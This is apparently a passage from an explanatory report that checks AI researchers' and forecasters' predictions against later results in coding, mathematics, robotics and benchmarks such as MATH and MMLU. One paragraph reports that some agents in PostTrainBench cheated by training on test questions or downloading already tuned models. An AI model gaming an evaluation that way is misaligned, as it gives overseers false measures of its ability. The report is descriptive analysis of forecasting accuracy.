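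Most people overlook that the Python question limits the system's input to a specification of what a sorted list is and several examples of lists in the course of a quicksort, a standard sorting method. OpenAI's Codex could write a working quicksort in 2021, but it had learned from a huge amount of public code, including many quicksorts. Someone who wanted a machine to work out the algorithm from examples would call that cheating. This objection has become weaker because later models write correct code for problems whose solutions they can't have memorised, and "met" is now the better verdict even on the strict reading.

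The song must also meet a standard of quality, "good enough to reach the US Top 40", and the system has to output the complete audio file. In November 2025 an AI-generated song under the name Breaking Rust topped Billboard's chart for country downloads, but that chart is far smaller than the main one, and a few thousand sales can be enough to lead it. Chart position also depends on promotion and the artist's fame, so a song may be good enough and still sell nothing. The 2016 survey's forecast was 2027, which leaves time for a clearer result.

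Five of the seven tasks that the organisers added in 2023 concern software or machine-learning research. One is to build a secure website that takes payments, which respondents expected AI to be able to do by 2028. By 2025, companies were selling coding agents, programs that let a language model write, run and correct code by itself. Given a written specification, these agents could build a website that takes payments. The only real doubt is whether it would be secure, and a site can avoid most of the danger by passing card details to a payment company, as human developers usually do.

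They also expected AI to fine-tune a language model by 2028, which means training an existing model a little further to do better on a chosen test. PostTrainBench set almost exactly this task, giving agents a base model, one graphics processor and ten hours. The agents improved the models' scores, but some cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a model that someone else had already tuned, so "met" applies to the runs without cheating.

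Respondents expected AI to take much longer, until 2042, to produce a paper "that could be accepted at a leading machine learning conference". In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at the ICLR conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Sakana then withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference, and Sakana's staff had chosen which three papers to send. Under the survey question, the AI gets a one-sentence description of the research topic and no further human input, so choosing the best of many attempts arguably counts as help. Even so, a result this close to meeting the criteria two years after the survey makes 2042 look far too late.

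Respondents were perhaps further off about finding and patching a security flaw in an open-source project with over 100,000 users. They placed it last among the tasks they expected within ten years, so around 2033. In August 2025, seven teams' automated systems found and patched flaws in widely used open-source software in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Respondents to the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* had dated finding a software vulnerability to 2024.8. The two questions differ, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable because Zhang and colleagues reworded so many questions. Even so, it is hard to see why patching the flaw as well should take another eight years.

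### Mathematics

Respondents were most pessimistic about mathematics. In 2016 they gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, within 34 years, and of proving publishable theorems within 43. By 2023 the Putnam estimate had fallen to within ten years. For that year, Grace and colleagues report estimates of 22 years for publishable theorems (2045) and 27 for solving a long-standing problem (2050).

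AI matched the best Putnam entrants about two years after that survey. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90. That paper had been public for almost a year, so the model could have seen solutions in training. The December 2025 paper was a cleaner test. AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom, solved all twelve problems soon after the contest, although some solutions came after the students' time limit. An openly available system called Numina-Lean-Agent did the same within weeks. This was 24 years earlier than the 2016 forecast, the largest error in the table that can now be measured with confidence.

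AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The check catches arguments that look right but are wrong, which language models are good at producing. However, it confirms only that the proof establishes the statement somebody typed in, which may differ from the intended problem. In late 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of a problem from the list left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was valid, but the statement lacked a condition that made the original problem much harder.

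Unchecked announcements have been much less reliable. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that the problems were marked as open only because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, which was useful but wasn't new mathematics.

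Better evidence came in 2026. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a Lean proof for another Erdős problem, number 728, with little human help. In May, OpenAI reported that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a finite set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Several leading mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers, examined the argument and wrote a paper explaining it. Their review is in principle weaker than a formal check, but it is the usual way mathematicians verify proofs and is much stronger evidence than a company's word.

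Whether the unit-distance result completes the task on long-standing problems depends on which problems count. Respondents forecast when AI would, "without more input from humans", solve one of a list of unsolved problems "such as the Millennium Prize problems". An Erdős conjecture that had stood for 80 years fits the words "long-standing unsolved problems", but it is a step below the Millennium problems, and Grace and colleagues label the task "Millennium Prize" in their charts. If the conjecture counts, the task took less than three years instead of the forecast 27. If only problems of Millennium rank count, the outcome depends on claims to have solved one, which should be accepted only once a proof checker or independent mathematicians have confirmed them.

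The task of proving publishable theorems is harder in one respect, because the system must also generate the theorems. It must "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today". The unit-distance proof may well meet a top journal's standard, but Erdős chose the question, and choosing a statement that is new, interesting and within reach is a large part of a mathematician's work. One success also does not show that AI can do this routinely. Even so, the remaining gap is much smaller than the one respondents saw in 2023, when they put the task 22 years away. The task counts as feasible if a laboratory could build such a system within a year, so it may already be feasible.

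### Physical tasks

Even if researchers underestimated AI in mathematics and code, they may have overestimated it in physical tasks. ESPAI offers only a little evidence on this, because just three of its original 32 tasks need a robot body: folding laundry, assembling any LEGO set from its instructions, and outrunning the fastest people over 5 km of city streets.

Laundry fits the expected pattern. The 2016 respondents forecast that robots would fold it in 5.6 years, sooner than they expected AI to handle StarCraft or simple Python code. The start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding clothes from a dryer in October 2024, and a year later an improved version folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. But the survey requires a robot to work "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", and the best-known demonstrations have been far slower. In this case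 the lack of a demonstration that meets this standard is evidence that no robot can do it yet, because several well-funded companies are trying to build one. The forecast was at least four years too early.

The LEGO forecast, which gave a 50% chance of success by 2024, has probably failed too. The robot has to build *any* set with non-specialised hardware, and no well-known system comes close. Fewer companies have tried this task than laundry, so this is weaker evidence than the laundry forecast.

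By contrast, the 2016 forecast that a robot would beat the fastest human runners over 5 km in 2028 seems to have been too late. In April 2025 the fastest humanoid robot in Beijing's half marathon needed two hours and 40 minutes. A year later a robot from the phone maker Honor finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human world record. At that average pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run. Robots and people ran in separate lanes, so it did not race the fastest runners directly, but there is little doubt that it could beat them.

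The errors seem to reverse for work with the hands, not for physical tasks in general. A running robot repeats one movement on a fairly predictable surface, while a robot handling a shirt has to deal with a different shape each time the shirt is dropped. Two late tasks and one early one can't establish this, but respondents have become more cautious about physical work. In 2016 they expected AI to be able to replace truck drivers by 2027. In 2023 they expected this around 2035, and their dates for surgeons and retail salespeople had also moved later. Only the date for AI researchers, the fourth occupation in the survey, had moved earlier. The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house by 2040.

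The 2016 forecasts were also almost no help in telling which tasks AI would do first, at least among the nine tasks in the table that have a 2016 date. Respondents expected AI to do five of these by 2026. Three have been done, one is disputed, and one has not been done. Of the four they expected later, AI has done two, and the other two are disputed. Respondents expected AI to do laundry before it could write Python, and to write a best-selling novel before it could match the best Putnam entrants. Nine tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and all 32 would make a better test.

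### Tasks that were already done

In 2022 and 2023 the organisers kept every task from the 2016 questionnaire, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it, and respondents gave dates in the future. In October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, the two tasks with the earliest 50% dates were simple Python code and the history essay. Poker came fifth, behind Angry Birds, although Pluribus had beaten professional poker players four years earlier.

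Part of the explanation is that respondents had no good way to say that a task had already been done. In the fixed-years format, someone who knew about Pluribus would have answered 100% for all three periods. But the gamma curve the analysts fitted to those answers must start at zero on the day of the survey. A curve with shape 2 and scale 1.5 reaches 99% after ten years, so it fits the answers almost perfectly, yet it puts the 50% date two and a half years after the survey, when the respondent meant that the task had been done four years before it.

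This also partly explains a result that sounds like growing pessimism. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that the dates for 15 had moved later and three had moved earlier. (They describe these as the tasks asked about in 2016, but that survey had 32. The 2016 paper's main chart shows 18.) Respondents in 2016 had dated poker, StarCraft, laundry and Angry Birds to 2022 or earlier. Nobody in 2023 could give a date before 2023, so all four dates had to move later, even if every respondent thought AI had done the tasks long ago.

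The three tasks whose forecast dates moved earlier were publishable theorems, the Putnam competition and a best-selling novel, which the 2016 respondents had placed furthest away of all the tasks in the chart. The dates for nearer tasks moved later, so the forecasts ended up closer together.

The format can't explain everything. In March 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 scored above the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, yet respondents in 2023 still expected AI to master the Atari task later than it would fine-tune a language model by itself. Perhaps they took "all Atari games" to mean the several hundred made for the console. Many had probably also never heard of Agent57. The organisers assigned each person four tasks at random, so a specialist in medical imaging might have had to forecast progress in video games. Respondents who had published at the two original conferences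 disagreed most with the others on this task, which AI had arguably already done. The two groups' forecasts differed by 4.5 years, compared with at most 0.6 years on all but one of the other repeated tasks.

The later waves are therefore of little use for scoring forecasts about tasks that had already been demonstrated before the survey. A forecast for poker made in 2023 reflects how people used the form and what they had read. The forecasts for mathematics, research papers and laundry are more useful, because AI had not yet done those tasks when people answered.

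### The shift between 2022 and 2023

Among the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11. On average, it moved 1.0 year earlier, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years. About fourteen months also passed between the surveys, so the average time remaining until the 50% date fell by roughly 2.2 years.

The change is real but modest. If each task's forecast had been equally likely to move earlier or later, 21 or more of the 32 would have moved earlier about one time in 18. The size of the average shift is stronger evidence. Grace and colleagues give a standard error of 0.18 years, although a standard deviation of 2.0 across 32 tasks would normally imply 0.35. Even with the larger figure, the average is almost three standard errors from zero. Both calculations treat the tasks as independent, which overstates the evidence, because a respondent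 impressed by ChatGPT would probably bring forward several dates at once. The new conferences in the 2023 sample can't explain much of the shift, because the two groups of authors agreed closely on most tasks.

In the same period, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Some of the difference is unavoidable, since a task forecast to be five years away can't move 13 years closer. If people had revised their views mainly because of what language models could now do, one would expect the largest changes in tasks such as coding and writing essays, but those dates had hardly any room left to move.

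The January 2024 preprint was confusing about the hard tasks. It said that respondents expected AI to manage "all but four" of the 39 tasks within ten years, but then listed six they expected to take longer. The journal version corrects this to "all but six".

| Task that respondents put more than ten years away in 2023 | Years to a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
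| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem | 27 |

Five of the six tasks are forms of research, and the other, wiring a house, is physical work. In 2023, respondents expected an AI researcher's work to be automated later than an electrician's. Three years later, people dispute whether AI can produce the papers and theorems, while no robot is close to wiring a house.

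## Benchmark forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

Forecasts of test scores avoid most of the arguments about wording that make forecasts of tasks hard to judge. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. Someone can check a forecast of the best score on 30 June 2022 by looking it up, without having to decide afterwards what "feasible" meant or how fast a robot should fold a shirt.

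A benchmark score also gives more information than a yes-or-no outcome. Forecasters can give a range, such as a 90% interval from 8% to 20%, and the result can fall inside it, just outside it or far from it. If the forecasters are well calibrated, about nine in ten results will fall inside their 90% intervals. With a fixed date, a checker also can't score only the forecasts that came true.

The organisers still need rules, for example on whether a model may use a calculator and which practice questions its developers may train it on. Both issues later affected real results.

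### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. He recruited 60 to 70 people through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy, and offered $5,000 in prizes per benchmark.

Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH, which Steinhardt's group had recently released, contains 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. The model has to produce the exact final answer, so guessing hardly helps. The best score at the time was 6.9%. The test's makers had observed that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and they expected substantial progress to need better algorithms as well as larger models.

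MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school physics to professional law and medicine. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Models had reached about 44%, and the benchmark's creators estimated that experts in each subject would score about 90%.

The other two benchmarks test vision. In the robust version of CIFAR-10, a model has to recognise pictures that someone has altered slightly to fool it. Something Something v2 consists of short videos of people handling objects.

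| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) places the MATH and MMLU results in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. On MATH, they had expected a gain of about 6 points in the first year and no score above 50% until 2025, but the first-year gain was 43 points. On MMLU, they had expected a gain of 13 points, and the gain was more than 23.

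If the four results were independent, well-calibrated 90% intervals would miss two or more of them only about 5% of the time. But large language models set both of the records that the forecasters missed, so the two misses probably have a common cause and are weaker evidence against the intervals than two independent misses would be. The vision results were unremarkable, though progress on the altered pictures was slower than forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying because the only one of the four measures to fall short was resistance to deliberate trickery, which is a safety property.

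The MATH result also depended on when Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. Minerva scored 50.3%, and Google happened to publish it on 30 June 2022, the day Steinhardt was to settle the question. The best earlier score was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Zhang and colleagues discuss this weakness of fixed dates in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They call such cases "close-call counterfactuals" and prefer forecasts that give a probability for every possible date, so that an event arriving a week late counts as a near miss. The MATH forecast still does badly by that standard. Its central path reached 50% in 2025, an error of three years that a day's delay would barely have changed.

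Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were careless. The average payout was about $20 per question, too little to pay for much research. Hypermind's software also capped the width of the distributions, so some intervals were narrower than forecasters wanted. But people without these limits did little better. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster, said that the cap hadn't constrained his own MATH forecast, and that even with a more flexible tool he would very probably have put the 50.3% result above his 95th percentile, though he thought the cap might have mattered for MMLU. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026. The group gave roughly a three-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would be lower than the one Minerva reached in 2022.

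Another commenter on the review offered a better excuse for the forecasts, which was that hardly anyone had tried to do well on MATH in 2021, so the low scores were weak evidence of how hard it was. The commenter also suggested a better method, which was to collect cases like LAMBADA, an older language test on which the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. A forecaster who had done this would have given MATH a much wider range, though the commenter admitted to saying so with hindsight.

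### Later rounds

After the first round, Steinhardt recorded his own forecasts for June 2023 and his reasons for them, so that he could check both later. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both fairly near the middle. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was slightly more accurate.

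The Hypermind forecasters missed again on MMLU. In July 2022, their median forecast for the following June was 72.5%, and the actual score fell far outside their range. Steinhardt wrote at the time of the forecast that 72.5% looked too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%. On MATH, where Minerva's result had just shown their earlier forecast to be badly wrong, their new range was narrow and contained the result.

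Steinhardt based his MATH forecast partly on a list of possible improvements and guesses at how many points each would add. He thought better ways of choosing among a model's attempts might add 8 points, more training data about 5, and better prompting 3 to 5. Most of the gain came from improvements roughly as large as he had guessed. But he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too, and that a new model could have less mathematical training than the previous record-holder, as GPT-4 apparently did.

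The researchers who reached 69.6% in 2023 had a stronger method that scored about 10 points higher, but Steinhardt excluded it because it relied on training data that the contest didn't allow. Soon afterwards another group reported 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could run code. One of the people who had collected human scores for MATH objected that the test-takers had worked without calculators, and that a short program can solve many competition problems by trying every possible answer. Other commenters saw no reason to forbid a tool that any user would have.

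The 2021 forecasts were no more accurate for later years. They predicted MATH scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Six months before the 2025 forecast date, Metaculus' question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8%, which left little room for further gains.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Steinhardt's contest had one group of forecasters, and he could only guess how AI researchers would have done on the same questions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) compared 80 superforecasters with 89 experts in AI, biological weapons, nuclear war, climate change and other threats.

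Participants first forecast alone. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, the organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups. Next they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions again before everyone submitted a new individual forecast. Finally, the teams read a summary of another team's reasoning and could revise once more. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, far longer than an ESPAI questionnaire takes.

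Most of the 59 questions were about catastrophes, but several were about AI tests whose results would be known within a few years. Participants forecast the best scores on MATH, MMLU, and QuALITY, a reading test with multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. QuALITY's questions are meant to require more than skimming, and people who read the whole passage get about 93% right. Participants also forecast the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for high-school students. It has six problems, each worth seven points, and contestants must write full proofs.

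Steinhardt compared the two groups' forecasts in 2023, before their questions resolved. In the first stage, superforecasters gave a 95th percentile of 55% for the 2024 MATH score, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. They had apparently not heard of Minerva. By October they had raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's first review as a warning against underestimating progress. The AI experts gave a median of 80% for 2024 and a 95th percentile of 95%.

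Steinhardt judged these forecasts early by comparing them with Metaculus forecasts from August 2023, which had almost a year's more information. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would. The chances of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. All four should have been near 5%. He therefore ranked the AI experts above the superforecasters, and both above Hypermind.

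This was a change from 2022, when Steinhardt suspected that the median machine-learning researcher would do even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. He admitted that his evidence was thin. He had been surprised by their MATH forecast himself, and someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond any model. A year later he suggested that the experts who volunteer for tournaments may be better forecasters than most, and that people take more care over a written forecast with a prize attached than over a casual remark. Both explanations are plausible, and both are reasons not to assume that the whole field would have forecast as well as the XPT experts.

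### What the accuracy report found

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, counting each part of a question separately. The probabilities below come from *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its accuracy report. For the three test scores, they are best read as the chance of a result at least as high as the actual one.

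| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. In 2022, the experts' median forecast for an AI gold medal was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold.

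The Olympiad's organisers marked DeepMind's answers, so DeepMind's result is enough to settle the question. OpenAI's result is weaker evidence because the company had former medallists mark its answers. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, described its system as an experimental research model that the company would not release for several months, so a forecast about what the public could use in July 2025 would have had a different answer.

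Unreleased models may also have affected the MMLU forecasts. One participant in both XPT and Hypermind wrote that he had abstained from the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for many months before the public did. OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. When the superforecasters gave their final 7.2%, a model capable of scoring 86.4% probably already existed, and they had no way of knowing. People inside the companies would have had an advantage from this information even if they were no better at judging how AI progresses.

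### Experts, superforecasters and trend lines

The experts gave the higher probability to what happened on all four AI outcomes. Taken one at a time, the outcomes favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The combined evidence is nearer to 4 to 1 than to the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the four ratios, because multiplying them assumes the outcomes are independent. They clearly aren't, since a single belief about how fast language models would improve would have moved all four forecasts. The experts didn't do well in absolute terms, though. An 8.6% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.84, and a 2.3% forecast has a score of 0.95, where the worst possible score is 1.

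The experts' advantage disappears across all 38 questions. The Institute found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the tournament's best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

The climate questions help explain why experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but only matched them overall. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts predicted that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air that year and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about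 AI and more wrong about climate technology. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, but general optimism among experts about their own fields would have produced the same pattern.

The Institute also compared the forecasters with two simple rules. The no-change rule predicts that a quantity will stay where it is, and the trend rule predicts that it will keep changing at its recent rate. Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

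This result is less damning than it sounds, because many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and "no change" is very hard to beat on such questions. The result is weak evidence about AI tests, where the no-change rule would have done very badly. In October 2022, it would have meant forecasting that the MATH score would stay at 50%.

How well a trend line would have predicted MATH scores depends on when it was drawn. The best score rose by 19.3 points between June 2022 and June 2023. Continuing at that rate for another 18 months gives 98.6% at the end of 2024, less than four points above the 94.8% at which Metaculus resolved its question. But XPT participants had to forecast in 2022, when the score had risen 43 points in the past year. A straight line at that rate would have passed 100% during 2023. Forecasters would have had to judge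 when progress would slow, although extrapolation was supposed to replace judgment. The safer lesson is to start from the trend when a benchmark has recently improved fast, and to require strong reasons before predicting a slowdown.

The Institute also found that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. The experts' better record of forecasting AI test results is therefore weak support for their higher estimates of the danger from AI.

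### Larger sets of near-dated questions

Steinhardt's first round had four results and XPT had four AI outcomes of this kind, and both included MATH and MMLU. Together they arguably amount to one surprise, the rapid rise of language models, which forecasters repeatedly failed to foresee. Larger sets of questions from slightly earlier don't show the same error.

For their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML. They received replies from 20% and used 296 of those replies for the forecasts. They asked about 22 milestones, 18 of them from the 2016 ESPAI survey, and got about 37 forecasts for each. They asked when someone would have achieved a milestone and made it public, which an outsider can check, rather than when it would be feasible.

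By January 2022, the 2019 forecasts implied that 1.65 of the milestones should have been reached, with a 95% range from 0 to 4. One had. The 2016 forecasts implied 3.92, with a range from 1 to 7, and two had. Neither result differs significantly from the forecast, and in both cases respondents had expected slightly more progress than happened. (The 2016 respondents were forecasting feasibility, so the comparison is slightly unfair to them.)

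A fairly accurate total can hide errors on single milestones. Agent57 reached the Atari milestone in March 2020. The 2016 respondents had given that milestone a 50% chance of being reached by late 2033, and the 2019 respondents by 2024, although they answered only about six months before DeepMind published the result. The forecast for Angry Birds moved later, from mid-2020 in the 2016 survey to late 2022 in the 2019 survey.

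Researchers had also begun to move their forecasts earlier before the contests, which was the right direction. Forecasts in the 2019 survey were earlier than those in the 2016 survey for 13 of the 18 shared milestones, even though the 2019 wording was stricter. The date for the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29.3 years earlier, and the date for publishable theorems moved 11.9 years earlier. These exact figures are not very reliable because there were so few forecasts per milestone.

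Researchers' long-range forecasts hardly moved between 2016 and 2019. The 2019 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker by 2060. Zhang and colleagues also got usable answers from 49 people who had answered in 2016, a rare case of a survey following the same researchers over time. Their 50% date for high-level machine intelligence went from 2062 to 2076. That shift was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that, three years before ChatGPT, these researchers had begun to expect human-level AI sooner.

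*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that in 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 Metaculus questions on AI progress, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. It also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Metaculus has defended its record on AI by pointing out that its forecasts beat naive baselines. Its Brier score on one set of yes-or-no questions was 0.207, only slightly better than the usual baseline of 0.25.

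Before 2022, forecasters sometimes overestimated AI progress and sometimes underestimated it. The large errors that all went in one direction were underestimates of progress in language and mathematics from 2022 onwards. If these all come from the same unexpected improvement in language models, they are good evidence that forecasters misjudged those models but poor evidence about the errors in future forecasts.

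### Contamination and usefulness

A high score can also overstate a model's ability, because developers train language models on internet text that includes many test questions and their answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports evidence of such contamination across widely used tests, and that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of the benchmark's release. If contamination raised the scores on MATH and MMLU, forecasters may have judged the models' abilities more accurately than the scores suggest, but their forecasts would still have been wrong because the questions were about scores.

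Leaked answers can't explain the Olympiad result, because the problems were new in July 2025 and the solutions were full proofs that experts had to read. Of the four tests, this one was the least exposed to leaks, yet the forecasters made their largest error on it, so leaks are unlikely to account for much of the pattern. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) extends the same protection to a whole benchmark by asking models about events that haven't happened yet, so no answer can be in the training data.

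A stronger objection is that a high test score doesn't guarantee useful ability. MATH checks only the final answer, so a model can get credit for faulty reasoning. Competition problems are also known to have fairly short solutions, an assurance that working mathematicians don't have. GPT-4 came close to the estimated expert score on MMLU, which includes questions from medical and legal exams, but it could not do the whole job of a doctor or lawyer. Shortly before the 2025 Olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned that some possible results would cause excitement without showing anything new. A gold medal was arguably a smaller advance than it seemed, because DeepMind's systems had come within one point of gold the year before. Neither of the 2025 systems solved the sixth and hardest problem.

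XPT's next questions will test usefulness more directly. In 2030 the Institute will be able to score forecasts of the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and of the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. It will also check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

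## Whether researchers noticed progress speeding up

Besides asking for forecasts, the ESPAI organisers asked researchers whether progress in their own area had sped up while they worked in it.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked respondents to name the area of AI in which they had worked longest, such as speech recognition or reinforcement learning, and to divide their time in it into two halves. It then asked, "In which half was the rate of progress in your area higher?" Respondents could choose the first half, the second half or "about the same".

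| Wave | Second half faster | First half faster | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% | 23% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% | 23% |

The figures in the first two columns are from Grace and colleagues, and the last column is the remainder. In each wave, at least three times as many people saw a speed-up as saw a slowdown. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that AI progress has accelerated over the respondents' careers.

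The share reporting a speed-up rose by only four percentage points between 2022 and 2023, while the forecast HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. The question's format may explain part of the difference, because respondents who already thought the second half was faster could not report that it now seemed much faster. ChatGPT also didn't speed up every area, and each respondent described only one.

### What a short career does to the answer

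The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, so half of the respondents were comparing periods of two and a half years or less. Someone with exactly five years' experience was comparing the period from October 2018 to April 2021 with the period from April 2021 to October 2023. The first period includes GPT-3 and the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, and the second includes ChatGPT and GPT-4.

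In 2016 the median was six years, according to Grace and colleagues, which puts the dividing line in mid-2013. Each wave therefore compares different years, and within a wave each person has their own dividing line. So the fall from 67% to 60% between 2016 and 2023 doesn't mean AI progress was accelerating less in 2023.

A short career also makes acceleration harder to notice. Suppose the rate of progress in an area grows by 10% every year. For someone who has worked there for T years, the ratio of progress in the second half to progress in the first is

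R = 1.1^(T/2)

Over 20 years, the second half contains 2.6 times as much progress as the first, which is hard to miss. The ratio is 1.27 over five years and only 1.10 over two. Few people could detect a 10% difference from memory, so some of those who answered "about the same" may have worked in areas that were speeding up.

Other influences probably push answers the opposite way, toward faster progress. Newcomers may not recognise an area's important advances until they have spent a few years learning it. Researchers also tend to move into areas where a lot is happening, and people whose area has stalled may stop publishing, which removes them from the mailing list. Either of these last two patterns would lead researchers to report a speed-up even if AI as a whole advanced at a constant rate.

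The minority who thought the first half was faster may have been right about their own areas. For example, someone who worked on board-game programs from 2015 to 2023 would have seen AlphaGo and AlphaZero in the first four years.

The question also doesn't define "rate of progress". Suppose the length of task an AI system can do doubles every seven months, starting from one minute. After two and a half years it can do tasks of about 20 minutes, and after five years tasks of more than six hours. Progress in the second half was nearly 20 times as large as in the first if counted in minutes, but equal if counted in doublings. Two researchers who watched the same steady trend could therefore give different but defensible answers.

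Asking researchers whether progress has sped up measures how progress felt to them. It isn't a forecast, because no later event can show that an answer was right or wrong. A researcher can also believe progress has sped up and still expect it to slow next year.

AI Impacts used the same questions to make a rough forecast. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it, and AI Impacts assumed that pace would continue. If an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, for example, the rest would take another 20. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly, and far below the 93 years they gave for full automation of labor.

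The projection ignores acceleration, so Grace and colleagues consider it too long for the areas it covers. In the example, if the second half had seen twice as much progress as the first, continuing at the second-half pace would cut the remaining time from 20 years to 15. But HLMI requires machines to do every task, and half of the areas would still be short of human level after the median of 19 years. Some areas, such as reinforcement learning, are methods, and machines might reach HLMI without them. The closeness of 19 and 24 years therefore only weakly supports the HLMI date.

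### Progress with half the inputs

ESPAI also asked what had driven progress. Respondents estimated how much less AI capabilities would have advanced over the past decade with only half as much of some input, such as funding. In 2016, each person answered for three of five inputs, chosen at random.

| Input reduced | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the cost of computing | 50% | 64 |
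| Progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 |
| Effort put into training data | 40% | 71 |
| Funding | 40% | 68 |
| Researcher effort | 30% | 71 |

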